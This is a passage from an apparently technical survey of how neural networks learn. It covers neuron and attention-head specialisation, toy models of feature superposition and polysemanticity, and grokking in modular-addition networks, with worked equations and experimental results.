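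If neurons leave the first saddle with nearly the same incoming weights, the first stage of learning makes them more alike, and they must take on different roles at later saddles. Earlier work found that in shallow ReLU networks, groups of neurons with proportional activations emerge or split at these later saddles. For deep networks, Bantzis and colleagues only conjecture that each further escape adds a direction. They also have not proved that gradient descent finds the fastest escape direction, which could require exponentially many neurons in the worst case.

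### Starting weights that favour one unit

When a network has two units but the task needs only one, one unit can learn it alone or both can share it. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the starting weights determine which happens. Specialisation here means that one unit accounts for a feature while the others stay inactive, which is narrower than a division of labour among several units.

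Their first model is a linear network with two hidden units and one output. Each unit, with its incoming and outgoing weights, forms a pathway, and the two pathways race to fit the same data. Let $\lambda$ be the squared outgoing weight minus the summed squares of the incoming weights. As in the diagonal network, this difference stays constant under gradient flow. For uncorrelated inputs of equal size, a pathway's learning speed depends on

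$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

For a task of strength 1, $k$ is 2 without imbalance and about 3.6 with an imbalance of 3. If one pathway is fast enough, it finishes learning before the slower one has made much progress. Little error then remains, so the second unit stays nearly unused. If the slower pathway has a similar imbalance, both learn part of the task. The outcome therefore depends on the pathways' relative imbalance.

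Jarvis and colleagues then studied nonlinear networks, training a "student" with two hidden units to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" with one. They set the student's two outgoing weights to $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$, so one weight is zero at $\theta = 0$ and the two are equal at $\theta = \pi/4$. How unevenly the two units contributed after training depended most on the asymmetry set by $\theta$, but also on the overall scale of the weights. This was true of both ReLU units and units with an S-shaped activation function.

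The result corrects the conclusion of Goldt and colleagues (2019) that S-shaped units specialise and ReLU units do not. By choosing suitable starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues made a student with ReLU units specialise and kept one with S-shaped units from specialising. Their experiment is less informative about how units acquire different roles, because the teacher has only one unit. The student can copy it perfectly with both units doing the same thing, so the task does not require them to differ, and uneven starting weights already favour one of them.

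Whether a student specialises can still affect how it learns later tasks. Jarvis and colleagues trained students on a second task while penalising changes to the weights that had been important for the first. With a moderate penalty, a specialised student learned the second task with its spare unit and retained the first task. In an unspecialised student both units were equally important, so the penalty either blocked new learning or failed to prevent forgetting. In a more realistic test, they trained an autoencoder on images of coloured 3D shapes, starting with smaller weights in the first layers of its encoder and larger ones in the last. This initialisation separated properties better in the hidden representation, with about the same reconstruction loss.

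### Attention heads that separate in stages

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, built a model in which heads perform a task better by taking on different roles. The model is simple enough to calculate how training proceeds. Each example is a sequence of $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the network must output that token.

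Each of $H$ heads has one trained vector $k_h$. It scores every token by multiplying the token's numbers by those of $k_h$ and adding up the products, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The output is the average over heads:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_{h\ell}\,x_\ell, \qquad p_{h\ell} = \frac{e^{k_h\cdot x_\ell}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{k_h\cdot x_{\ell'}}}.$$

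In the main version of the task, the signal is a sum of two hidden directions that are the same in every sequence. The first direction always has the same sign, while the second has a random sign in each sequence. If both have strength 1, the signal is (1, 1) or (1, −1). Ignoring noise, a head with the vector (1, 0) gives either signal a score of 1. A head with the vector (1, 1) gives the first signal a score of 2 and the second a score of 0, and a head with (1, −1) does the reverse. To use the second direction, the network needs both (1, 1) and (1, −1) heads.

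Sagitova and colleagues proved that, when $D$ is large, heads trained on a stream of new sequences first learn the constant direction together and then separate along the flipping direction. They move together at first because the average gradient along the constant direction is nonzero from the start. The average gradient along the flipping direction is zero when the heads have no component along it, because the two signs cancel. Each head starts with a random component there of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which grows exponentially like $\delta$ above. Learning the constant direction takes on the order of $D$ sequences, and separating the heads takes on the order of $D\log D$. In a simulation with two heads and $D$ = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant direction at around time 1 and to separate at around time 10.

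The proof of the second phase assumes a small starting scale and a weak constant signal, though simulations gave the same pattern outside these conditions. A heuristic argument and simulations support the conjecture that the separation time becomes exactly predictable, after rescaling, as $D$ grows. The theory also predicts that, with several fluctuating directions, the heads learn them one by one from the strongest to the weakest. The proof covers only the start of this sequence, and the later steps rest on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions of the equations.

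Even when heads separate, each may learn a mixture of features. With standard softmax, the heads learned mixtures such as the four combinations of plus and minus for two features. Sagitova and colleagues also tested an attention function that normalises the scores across all heads together, so that a head with low scores contributes little. With this function, heads tended to align with single features. In a digit-detection task based on MNIST, standard heads mixed several digits, while jointly normalised heads showed distinct digits. The data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the architecture.

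### More data instead of more training

In the model above, every training step uses new sequences, so the number of steps and the amount of data rise together. If heads separate late, the optimiser may have taken a long time to leave a saddle, or the earlier sequences may not have contained enough evidence to identify the feature.

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated these explanations by leaving training out of the calculation. They used the same task with a fixed set of $N$ sequences and calculated which weights minimise the training loss plus a squared penalty on the weights. Any difference between the weights calculated for different dataset sizes is then a property of the minimum, so it would appear with any optimiser that finds it.

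In this analysis, $N$ and $D$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\alpha = N/D$. When the penalty is large enough and $\alpha$ is small, the two heads are identical at the minimum and use only the constant direction. Above a critical $\alpha$, the heads begin to separate along the flipping direction, and the test error has a kink at the critical value. If there are several fluctuating features of unequal strength, each has its own critical $\alpha$, and the heads recover the stronger features from less data. SGD also learns the stronger features earlier in training, so seeing them appear first does not show whether the amount of data or the dynamics of SGD is responsible.

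In one limit, the same number governs both. Suppose that all features fluctuate, and let $C$ be the downward curvature of the loss at zero weights, along the strongest feature. During training, a small component $m$ along this feature grows as $e^{C\tau}$, where $\tau$ is now the training time. For a fixed dataset with a strong penalty of strength $\lambda$ and a proportionally large amount of data, the objective near $m = 0$ changes by

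$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2 .$$

The minimum moves away from zero only when $\alpha > \lambda/C$. With $C = 2$ and $\lambda = 10$, learning the feature takes more than five sequences per dimension. With greater curvature, the feature is thus learned sooner and from less data. The threshold also depends on the penalty and the architecture. Catteau and colleagues calculated that an ideal statistical method could recover the features from fewer sequences than the attention layer needs.

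With a weak penalty, there can also be an intermediate range of $\alpha$ in which the heads differ but neither has learned the flipping feature. In a small dataset with many dimensions, some directions distinguish the right tokens by chance. Two different heads can fit more of these directions than two identical ones, which lowers the training loss but does not help on new sequences. In this range, both heads align equally with every true feature and differ only in directions that carry no signal. To show useful specialisation, a researcher therefore has to check what the difference between the heads contributes on new data, as well as finding that they attend to different tokens.

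These results depend on an unproved assumption called replica symmetry. Catteau and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics, which considers many copies of the network fitted to the same data and calculates how similar they are. Replica symmetry roughly means that all pairs of copies are equally similar, which could be false if the good solutions form many separate clusters. Mathematicians have justified the assumption for convex losses, which have no separate minima, and for some other losses under specific conditions, but not for this attention model. If it is false, the critical values and the claim about which solution is the global minimum could be wrong.

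In the cases Catteau and colleagues simulated, gradient-based training from random starts, with $D$ in the thousands, gave errors and alignments that matched the calculation's predictions. But a simulation at finite size can't establish an exact kink, and training may miss a lower minimum. Catteau and colleagues say that weak penalties, where heads differ without learning the feature, need the most scrutiny.

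### Syntactic heads in BERT

Catteau and colleagues arrived at this theory through an experiment on BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a noun and its article. Chen and colleagues (2024) had found that these heads appear as the loss drops sharply during training. Catteau and colleagues asked how the heads' appearance depends on the number of different training sequences.

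The model was a small BERT with four layers of eight heads, trained from random weights. The training sets contained between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences from books and Wikipedia, each 128 tokens long, and every larger set included the smaller ones. The same 15% of tokens were hidden on every pass, instead of the usual new selection each time, so that repeated passes did not add new prediction problems. Each dataset size had five training runs with different starting weights, batch orders and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Each run lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, so the network saw each sequence about 2,560 times with the smallest dataset and about 43 times with the largest.

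They measured specialisation on 1,000 separate newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked each word's grammatical parent. For each head, they checked how often the word with the strongest attention link was the parent. They reported the best head's score at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text.

The score was low for small datasets and rose sharply over a limited range of $N$, where the loss curves also changed abruptly. The five runs differed most near this rise, as often happens near a phase transition in physics. In runs tracked from start to finish, the sudden drop in the loss and the rise in the score occurred only with enough data. Networks trained on small datasets began to overfit early, and further passes over the same sequences did not produce the heads. This is good evidence that training time alone is not enough to produce them in this setting.

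The experiment is weaker evidence that the loss minimum changes as it does in the solvable model, because the selected checkpoints are not minima of the training loss and come from different points in training. In a check with two runs per setting, the heads appeared at learning rates from half to four times the original, but the critical dataset size depended on the rate. The four most common grammatical relations also emerged at about the same $N$, so the experiment does not show the successive thresholds that the model predicts for features of unequal strength. To test the statistical explanation more directly, Catteau and colleagues propose training with several procedures, each to convergence on a penalised loss, and checking whether the heads appear at the same dataset size in all of them.

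## Toy-model experiments on features that share neurons

Rare features can share a neuron with little confusion because two of them seldom occur together. A neuron that responds to only one feature, present in 1% of inputs, fires on 1% of inputs, but one that responds to any of 20 such unrelated features fires on about 18%. Sparse features can therefore produce neurons that fire more often than any one feature occurs and are harder to interpret than the features themselves.

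Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, which makes it hard to study how they share neurons. In a toy model, the researcher creates the features and knows exactly what each one does.

### An autoencoder with too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It receives $n$ feature values $x$, compresses them into a smaller number $m$ of hidden values $h = Wx$, and rebuilds the input with the same weights:

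$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, so when a network stores more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

The experimenters control each feature's probability $p$ of being active and its importance $I_i$, which multiplies its squared error in the loss. An active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and an inactive feature's value is zero.

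The hidden layer has no ReLU, so rotating it doesn't change the output, as in the linear networks of the previous section. The basic experiment is therefore about overlapping directions rather than individual neurons. In further toy models, Elhage and colleagues found both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and networks that computed absolute values of features in superposition.

### Two features in one dimension

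The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden value. Let the first feature have a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, with no biases. The hidden value is then $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

| Input | Hidden value | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) | 0 |
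| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.5 |

The network makes errors only when both features are active, and each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two uniform random numbers has a mean square of 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, which gives an expected total squared error of $p^2/3$.

The model could instead store one feature perfectly and always output the mean of the other, $p/2$. The expected error is then the variance of the dropped feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.05$, the expected error is about 0.0008 with sharing and about 0.016 with a dropped feature, roughly 19 times as large.

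The advantage of sharing a neuron depends on the ReLU. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with this encoding, a linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. For two features, the total error is at least as large as if one were dropped entirely, so sharing doesn't help a linear network, however rare the features are. At $p = 0.05$, the ReLU readout leaves only 2.6% of the variance unexplained.

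The comparison also depends on how important each feature is. Suppose that an error on the second feature counts $I$ times as much as one on the first. At $p = 0.05$, sharing beats dropping either feature as long as $I$ is between about 0.03 and 37.5. At $p = 0.5$ the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 1.5, and when $p$ is above 4/7, sharing is not the best option for any $I$. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of frequency and importance. They found the same three outcomes for the second feature (ignored, shared, or alone in the dimension), with abrupt boundaries where two arrangements have equal loss.

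Larger models behaved similarly. One had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When trained on features that were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the output ReLU stored only the most important features, one per dimension, however often the features were active.

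Correlations in the data affected which features shared space. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there was too little room. With still less room, they merged into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. The experimenters changed only the data in these comparisons, so the results are strong evidence that the data determine how features share space in this model. The results are weaker evidence about language models, whose features are not supplied as separate, labelled inputs.

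### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget that training divides among features. The capacity of feature $i$ is the fraction of a dimension that it receives:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Two features with opposite directions and equal lengths have a capacity of 1/2 each, and three that form an equilateral triangle have 2/3 each. The total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

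At the lowest loss, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that has part of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its first bit would reduce the loss by less than this shared amount, and a whole dimension if its last bit still reduces the loss by more. Features share dimensions when capacity has diminishing returns, but when it has increasing returns, the best solution gives whole dimensions to some features and nothing to others.

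Scherlis and colleagues calculated the best division for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i \left(\|W_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2,$$

where $k$ is the mean of $x_i^4$. The first term is the cost of giving features the wrong strength, including leaving them out, and the second is the cost of interference. Rare features with the same variance take larger values when they are active, which raises $k$. If active values are uniform over a range centred on zero, $k = 1.8/p$. Rarity thus makes it relatively more expensive to omit a feature than to let it interfere, and sharing can only pay when $k$ is above 3, which here means $p$ below 0.6.

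In an example with six features and three neurons, $p = 0.1$ and five of the features have an importance of 1. The formulas give the sixth feature no capacity if its importance is below 0.18, half a dimension if it is 1, and a whole dimension if it is above 2.1. If $p$ is 0.6 or more, the sixth feature's capacity jumps from zero to a whole dimension as its importance passes 1. Trained networks with squared, ReLU and GELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) neurons showed the same general pattern.

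The two toy models differ in how widely they spread each feature. Elhage and colleagues found that in a version of the autoencoder with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of frequencies, because most features formed opposite pairs. Individual capacities also clustered at values such as 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Such a layer could be rotated so that each neuron held only a few features. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share capacity overlap in one large group, so every neuron mixes many of them under any rotation. They attribute the difference to architecture, though the tasks also differ, since one network must recover every feature and the other only a single sum.

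### Sharing by accident

The capacity calculation describes the lowest-loss solution, which training may not reach. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues found that features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the random starting weights.

The autoencoder has $n$ features and $m \geq n$ hidden neurons. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and the loss includes an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Reconstruction pushes each of a feature's weights up in proportion to that weight's size, as in the diagonal network, while the penalty pulls every weight towards zero by a constant amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and weights below it shrink. The threshold rises during training until a single neuron carries the feature, usually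 the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

Two features may start with their largest weights on the same neuron, which happens with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

With 100 features and 100 neurons, this gives about 50 colliding pairs. Getting the expected number down to one takes 4,950 neurons.

A collision lasts only if the two weights have opposite signs, in which case the output ReLUs separate the two features perfectly, as in the two-feature example. If the weights have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's output, and this interference pushes the weaker feature off the neuron. About half the collisions survive, or roughly $n^2/4m$. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts that the number of shared neurons falls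 from 64 to 4 over this range, and their counts followed it closely.

Sharing a neuron does not increase the reconstruction error in this experiment because no input contains two features. If features sometimes occurred together, giving each its own neuron would lower the error, but the penalty could still prevent them from separating. Suppose that two features have weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on two neurons, so that the second neuron is unused. Changing the second feature's weights to (−1, ε) raises the penalty in proportion to ε but alters the reconstruction only in proportion to ε². For small ε, the added penalty outweighs any improvement in reconstruction, so gradient descent leaves the features together. Features that often occur together might still separate earlier in training, while their weights are spread over many neurons, but testing this would require inputs with more than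 one feature.

Unlike ReLU neurons, the hidden neurons in this model can also take negative values, so two features could not share a ReLU neuron in quite this way. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons, and not only the L1 penalty, can cause accidental sharing.

### How to tell scarcity from accident

Knowing that a neuron is polysemantic is not enough to determine how it became so. Neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. In the linear networks of the previous section, for example, one neuron can carry the sum of two features and another their difference, although the features' directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, not by what single neurons respond to.

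Widening the layer tests more directly whether features share neurons because there are too few neurons or by accident. With 100 features, a shortage cannot explain any sharing in a layer of 100 or more neurons. Accidental sharing declines only gradually as the layer widens, from about 25 shared neurons in a layer of 100 to about 12 in a layer of 200.

Another test is to add up the features' capacities. When neurons are scarce, the capacities in the lowest-loss solution add up to the number of neurons. Accidental sharing gives a lower total. For example, in a layer of 100 neurons with 25 shared pairs, 25 neurons represent no features and the capacities add up to only 75. A researcher could also hand-build a solution with one neuron per feature and resume training from it. If the sharing was accidental, this solution's loss is no higher than the original's, and training should leave it intact.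 The hand-built solution has to omit some features if neurons are scarce.

Retraining from new random weights can help show whether features share neurons by accident or because neurons are scarce, but only if the data contain correlations between features. With such data, accidental pairings should change at random from run to run, while scarcity should tend to pair features that rarely occur together. If all features are equally common and independent, both causes produce random pairings.

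These tests need a known list of features, so they are hard to apply to language models. Even counts of polysemantic neurons in language models can be misleading. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to express different concepts may share a word. For example, a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may only be detecting the word "bank".

### How the geometry forms during training

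Gradient descent does not always find the best arrangement of features, even in the toy autoencoder. When Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, training sometimes got stuck in worse geometries, so they had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. They made one feature progressively rarer than the others. The best arrangement was a slightly deformed pentagon until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, when it became two pairs of opposite features with the rare feature left out.

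Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) followed training in an autoencoder with six features and two dimensions. Each input had one active feature. They identified 18 low-loss arrangements where the gradient is zero. In each, the feature directions form a polygon. The arrangements differ in the number of corners and in how many biases are positive or strongly negative. The loss levelled off near one arrangement and then, in some runs, dropped suddenly as the network moved to another. One network passed through two four-cornered arrangements before reaching a pentagon. This pattern resembles the saddle-to-saddle learning described in the previous section.

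They compared these paths with Bayesian learning, which has no training steps. It assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, given $N$ examples. A region of settings is more probable if its free energy is lower, and for large $N$ this is approximately

$$F = NL + q \ln N + c,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $q$ is a measure of complexity called the learning coefficient, and $c$ is a constant for the region. The loss term eventually dominates, but with few examples a simpler arrangement can be more probable despite its higher loss. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a $q$ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a $q$ of 8.5. Once the constants are included, the formula predicts that the hexagon becomes more probable at about 600 examples, and random sampling from the Bayesian distribution confirmed this.

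Gradient descent also moved from simpler arrangements with higher loss to more complex ones with lower loss. But the Bayesian result describes changes as the number of examples grows, while the training paths show changes over training steps. Both could change in the same direction for different reasons, and Chen, Lau and colleagues propose a link between them only as a hypothesis.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains the polygons by analysing all the overlaps together, through the matrix $F = WW^\top$ (unrelated to the free energy above). This matrix divides the hidden space into perpendicular subspaces, its eigenspaces, and stretches each by a single factor, its eigenvalue. Suppose three unit-length features form a triangle in a plane and two more form an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it. The eigenvalue is 1.5 for the plane and 2 for the line.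 When a feature lies inside one eigenspace, its capacity is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue, so each triangle feature has 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2. The five capacities add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 autoencoders on 1,024 features, with 16 to 512 dimensions and a range of feature frequencies. The total capacity was always close to the number of dimensions. They proved that if the two are equal, every feature lies within a single eigenspace and the features in each eigenspace are balanced across all its directions. Regular polygons have this property. When features were very rare, the total capacity fell slightly short of the number of dimensions and a minority of features spread over several eigenspaces.

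Ivanov and colleagues also derived equations for gradient flow, in which each eigenvalue changes at a rate proportional to its size. This is the same proportional growth seen in single weights of the diagonal network, but here it applies to whole groups of features. Under these equations, balanced arrangements of equally frequent features can stop changing. They only hypothesise that training returns to such an arrangement after a disturbance. They also observe that training fills the available capacity, but do not prove that it must.

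Superposition may in turn affect how a network learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, compressed 1,024 features with a fixed random matrix and trained the weights that act on the compressed values. An uncompressed network learned frequent features first and rare ones much later, whereas the compressed network improved on all of them together. However, only the compressed network had an output ReLU and a trained bias, so compression was not the only difference between the two. Because the matrix never changed, the experiment cannot show how superposition forms.

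### Changing superposition with weight decay

The amount of superposition can change even when the data and architecture stay the same. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained autoencoders on 1,000 features with 10 to 100 dimensions and varied only the strength of weight decay. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With strong weight decay, the networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions. With negative weight decay, they represented nearly all 1,000.

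The negative weight-decay settings pulled the length of every feature's vector towards 1, rather than simply reversing weight decay. This directly favours storing every feature, so the strong superposition in those runs is partly a result of the setup. The runs with ordinary decay are better evidence about normal training. Their results fit the L1 effect of weight decay on products, since the autoencoder reconstructs feature $i$ with strength $\|W_i\|^2$, a sum in which each weight is multiplied by itself. However, that effect is weaker under AdamW, and Liu and colleagues used a modified version of AdamW.

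Networks with more superposition had a lower loss than others with the same number of dimensions. Strong weight decay kept the features more separate but eliminated many of them.

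## Experiments on arithmetic tasks, where one circuit replaces another

In the toy models above, the experimenters supplied the features, but a network trained on an arithmetic task gets only questions and answers and has to find features that produce the answers. These tasks are small enough that researchers can often test a network on every possible question and work out from its weights how it gets the answer.

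Power and colleagues (2022) found that a network trained on arithmetic tasks can answer every training question correctly, fail on the remaining questions for a long time, and then quickly become accurate on those too. They called this grokking. Wrong answers on the training data cannot cause the later improvement, because the network already answers all of those questions correctly.

### Adding numbers with waves

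The usual task is addition modulo $p$, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $p = 12$, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

A network can solve the task by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ go round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, or logit, of $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$. When $p$ is prime, this is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer is 2:

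| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer scores highest, 0.69 above the next best. Adding the two waves raises this lead to 2.5, because both are high only at the right answer.

Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give the same cosines, so there are $(p-1)/2$ distinct nonzero frequencies, which is 11 for $p = 23$ and 56 for $p = 113$. A network does not need all of them. With $p = 113$, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's score of 1. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer a score of −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

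The difficult step is to combine the two inputs, which arrive separately. It relies on the identity

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

and a similar one for the sine. Both need products of a wave in $a$ with a wave in $b$, so a purely linear network cannot compute them.

### A transformer taken apart

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons had learned this method. They trained it with AdamW and strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for $p = 113$. It soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

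When Nanda and colleagues rewrote the weights as sums of waves, only six of the 56 frequencies were large in the layer that reads the numbers. The later layers used five of those, which they called the key frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single key frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. Replacing the activations of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one key frequency from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%.

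Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four key frequencies each. The task and architecture thus led reliably to a wave-based circuit, but the starting weights affected its frequencies, which differed from run to run.

### Progress that test accuracy does not show

Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, so they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They computed a restricted loss by keeping only the key frequencies in the outputs. This loss falls as the wave circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. They also computed an excluded loss on the training data by removing the key frequencies. This loss rises only when the network starts to depend on those frequencies, because a network that has memorised its answers hardly uses them.

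During the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training data. The excluded loss fell along with the training loss, and the restricted loss stayed high. The general circuit formed from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the sum of squared weights shrank, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The test loss fell suddenly only in the third phase, which Nanda and colleagues call clean-up and which lasted until about epoch 14,000. In this phase the sum of squared weights dropped sharply and the weights became sparser when expressed as waves. The general circuit had existed for thousands of epochs by then, but the memorised answers had interfered with it on new questions.

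The timing of the falls in squared weights suggests that weight decay drives circuit formation and clean-up. Varying the weight decay gives better evidence. With less of it, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or another regulariser these networks did not grok. The amount of data also matters, since with enough training pairs the training and test losses fell together, with no delay between them.

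Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could see the circuit growing before accuracy changed, but could not predict when the change would come.

### One frequency per neuron

The transformer experiments left open how a neuron comes to have one frequency, and how hundreds of such neurons produce one answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied both questions with $p = 23$ in a simpler network, which had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and no biases or attention. They trained it with AdamW, using all 529 pairs in most experiments.

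Each neuron has 23 incoming weights, one for each number, and 23 outgoing weights, one for each answer. For the inputs $x$ and $y$, its weighted sum is the weight for $x$ plus the weight for $y$. After training, both sets of weights in every neuron followed cosine curves of the same frequency:

$$\text{incoming}[j] = A\cos(\omega_k j + \phi), \qquad \text{outgoing}[j] = B\cos(\omega_k j + \psi).$$

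Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Their waves had similar sizes, and neurons that shared a frequency had phases $\phi$ spread evenly around the circle. The network is thus highly specialised, and sparse when described in terms of waves, but few individual weights are near zero. Its activations are not sparse either, since the sum of two values from a cosine curve is positive about half the time.

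In every neuron the outgoing phase $\psi$ was also twice the incoming phase $\phi$. This is easiest to explain for a neuron that squares its weighted sum. Adding the two incoming weights gives

$$2A\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega_k(x-y)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega_k(x+y)}{2}+\phi\right),$$

and squaring doubles the angle in the last cosine. The result contains a wave in $x+y$ with phase $2\phi$. An outgoing wave with the same phase lines up with it exactly at the answer $x+y$.

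The ReLU of a weighted sum $h$ equals $(h + |h|)/2$, and the part proportional to $h$ cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases. The remaining part, $|h|/2$, is the same for $h$ and $-h$, as a square is. He et al. checked this by replacing the ReLU in a trained network with other activation functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|h|$, $h^2$ or $h^4$, but fell to about chance with $h$ or $h^3$.

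### Competition inside a neuron

A neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 frequencies at once. While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron develops almost independently of the others. Let $D = 2\phi - \psi$ be its misalignment, which is zero when the outgoing phase is right. For squaring neurons under gradient flow, He and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \approx 2pAB\cos D, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} \approx pA^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4B - \frac{A^2}{B}\right)\sin D.$$

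Waves at a given frequency grow fast when their phases are well aligned, and larger waves generally align faster. A misalignment of 60° halves the initial growth rate. If the misalignment exceeds 90°, the waves shrink until their phases have turned enough to bring it below 90°.

Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned and $A = \sqrt{2}B$ for both, a ratio that the equations preserve. Their values of $B$ start at 0.00010 and 0.00008. When the first reaches 0.01, the second is at about 0.00038, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to about 26. In the diagonal network, two weights with equal signals would have kept their starting ratio. Here the relative growth rate rises with size, so a small lead is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron.

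He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, borrowing a term from pruning experiments. The "ticket" here is a frequency, whereas in pruning it is a small subnetwork. In their simulations, the winning frequency usually started with a comparatively large amplitude and little misalignment.

### How phases cancel errors

Even a neuron with the right phases gives a noisy answer. For squaring neurons, its contribution to the score of answer $j$ is proportional to

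$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega_k(x-y)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(\omega_k(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(\omega_k j+2\phi) + \cos(\omega_k(x+y+j)+4\phi)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase, $\phi$. These errors cancel across, for example, four neurons with the same frequency and phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Doubling the phases gives 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which are opposite in pairs, so the middle terms add up to zero. Multiplying the original phases by four gives 0°, 180°, 360° and 540°, so the last terms cancel too. The first term does not contain $\phi$, so it adds up across all four neurons.

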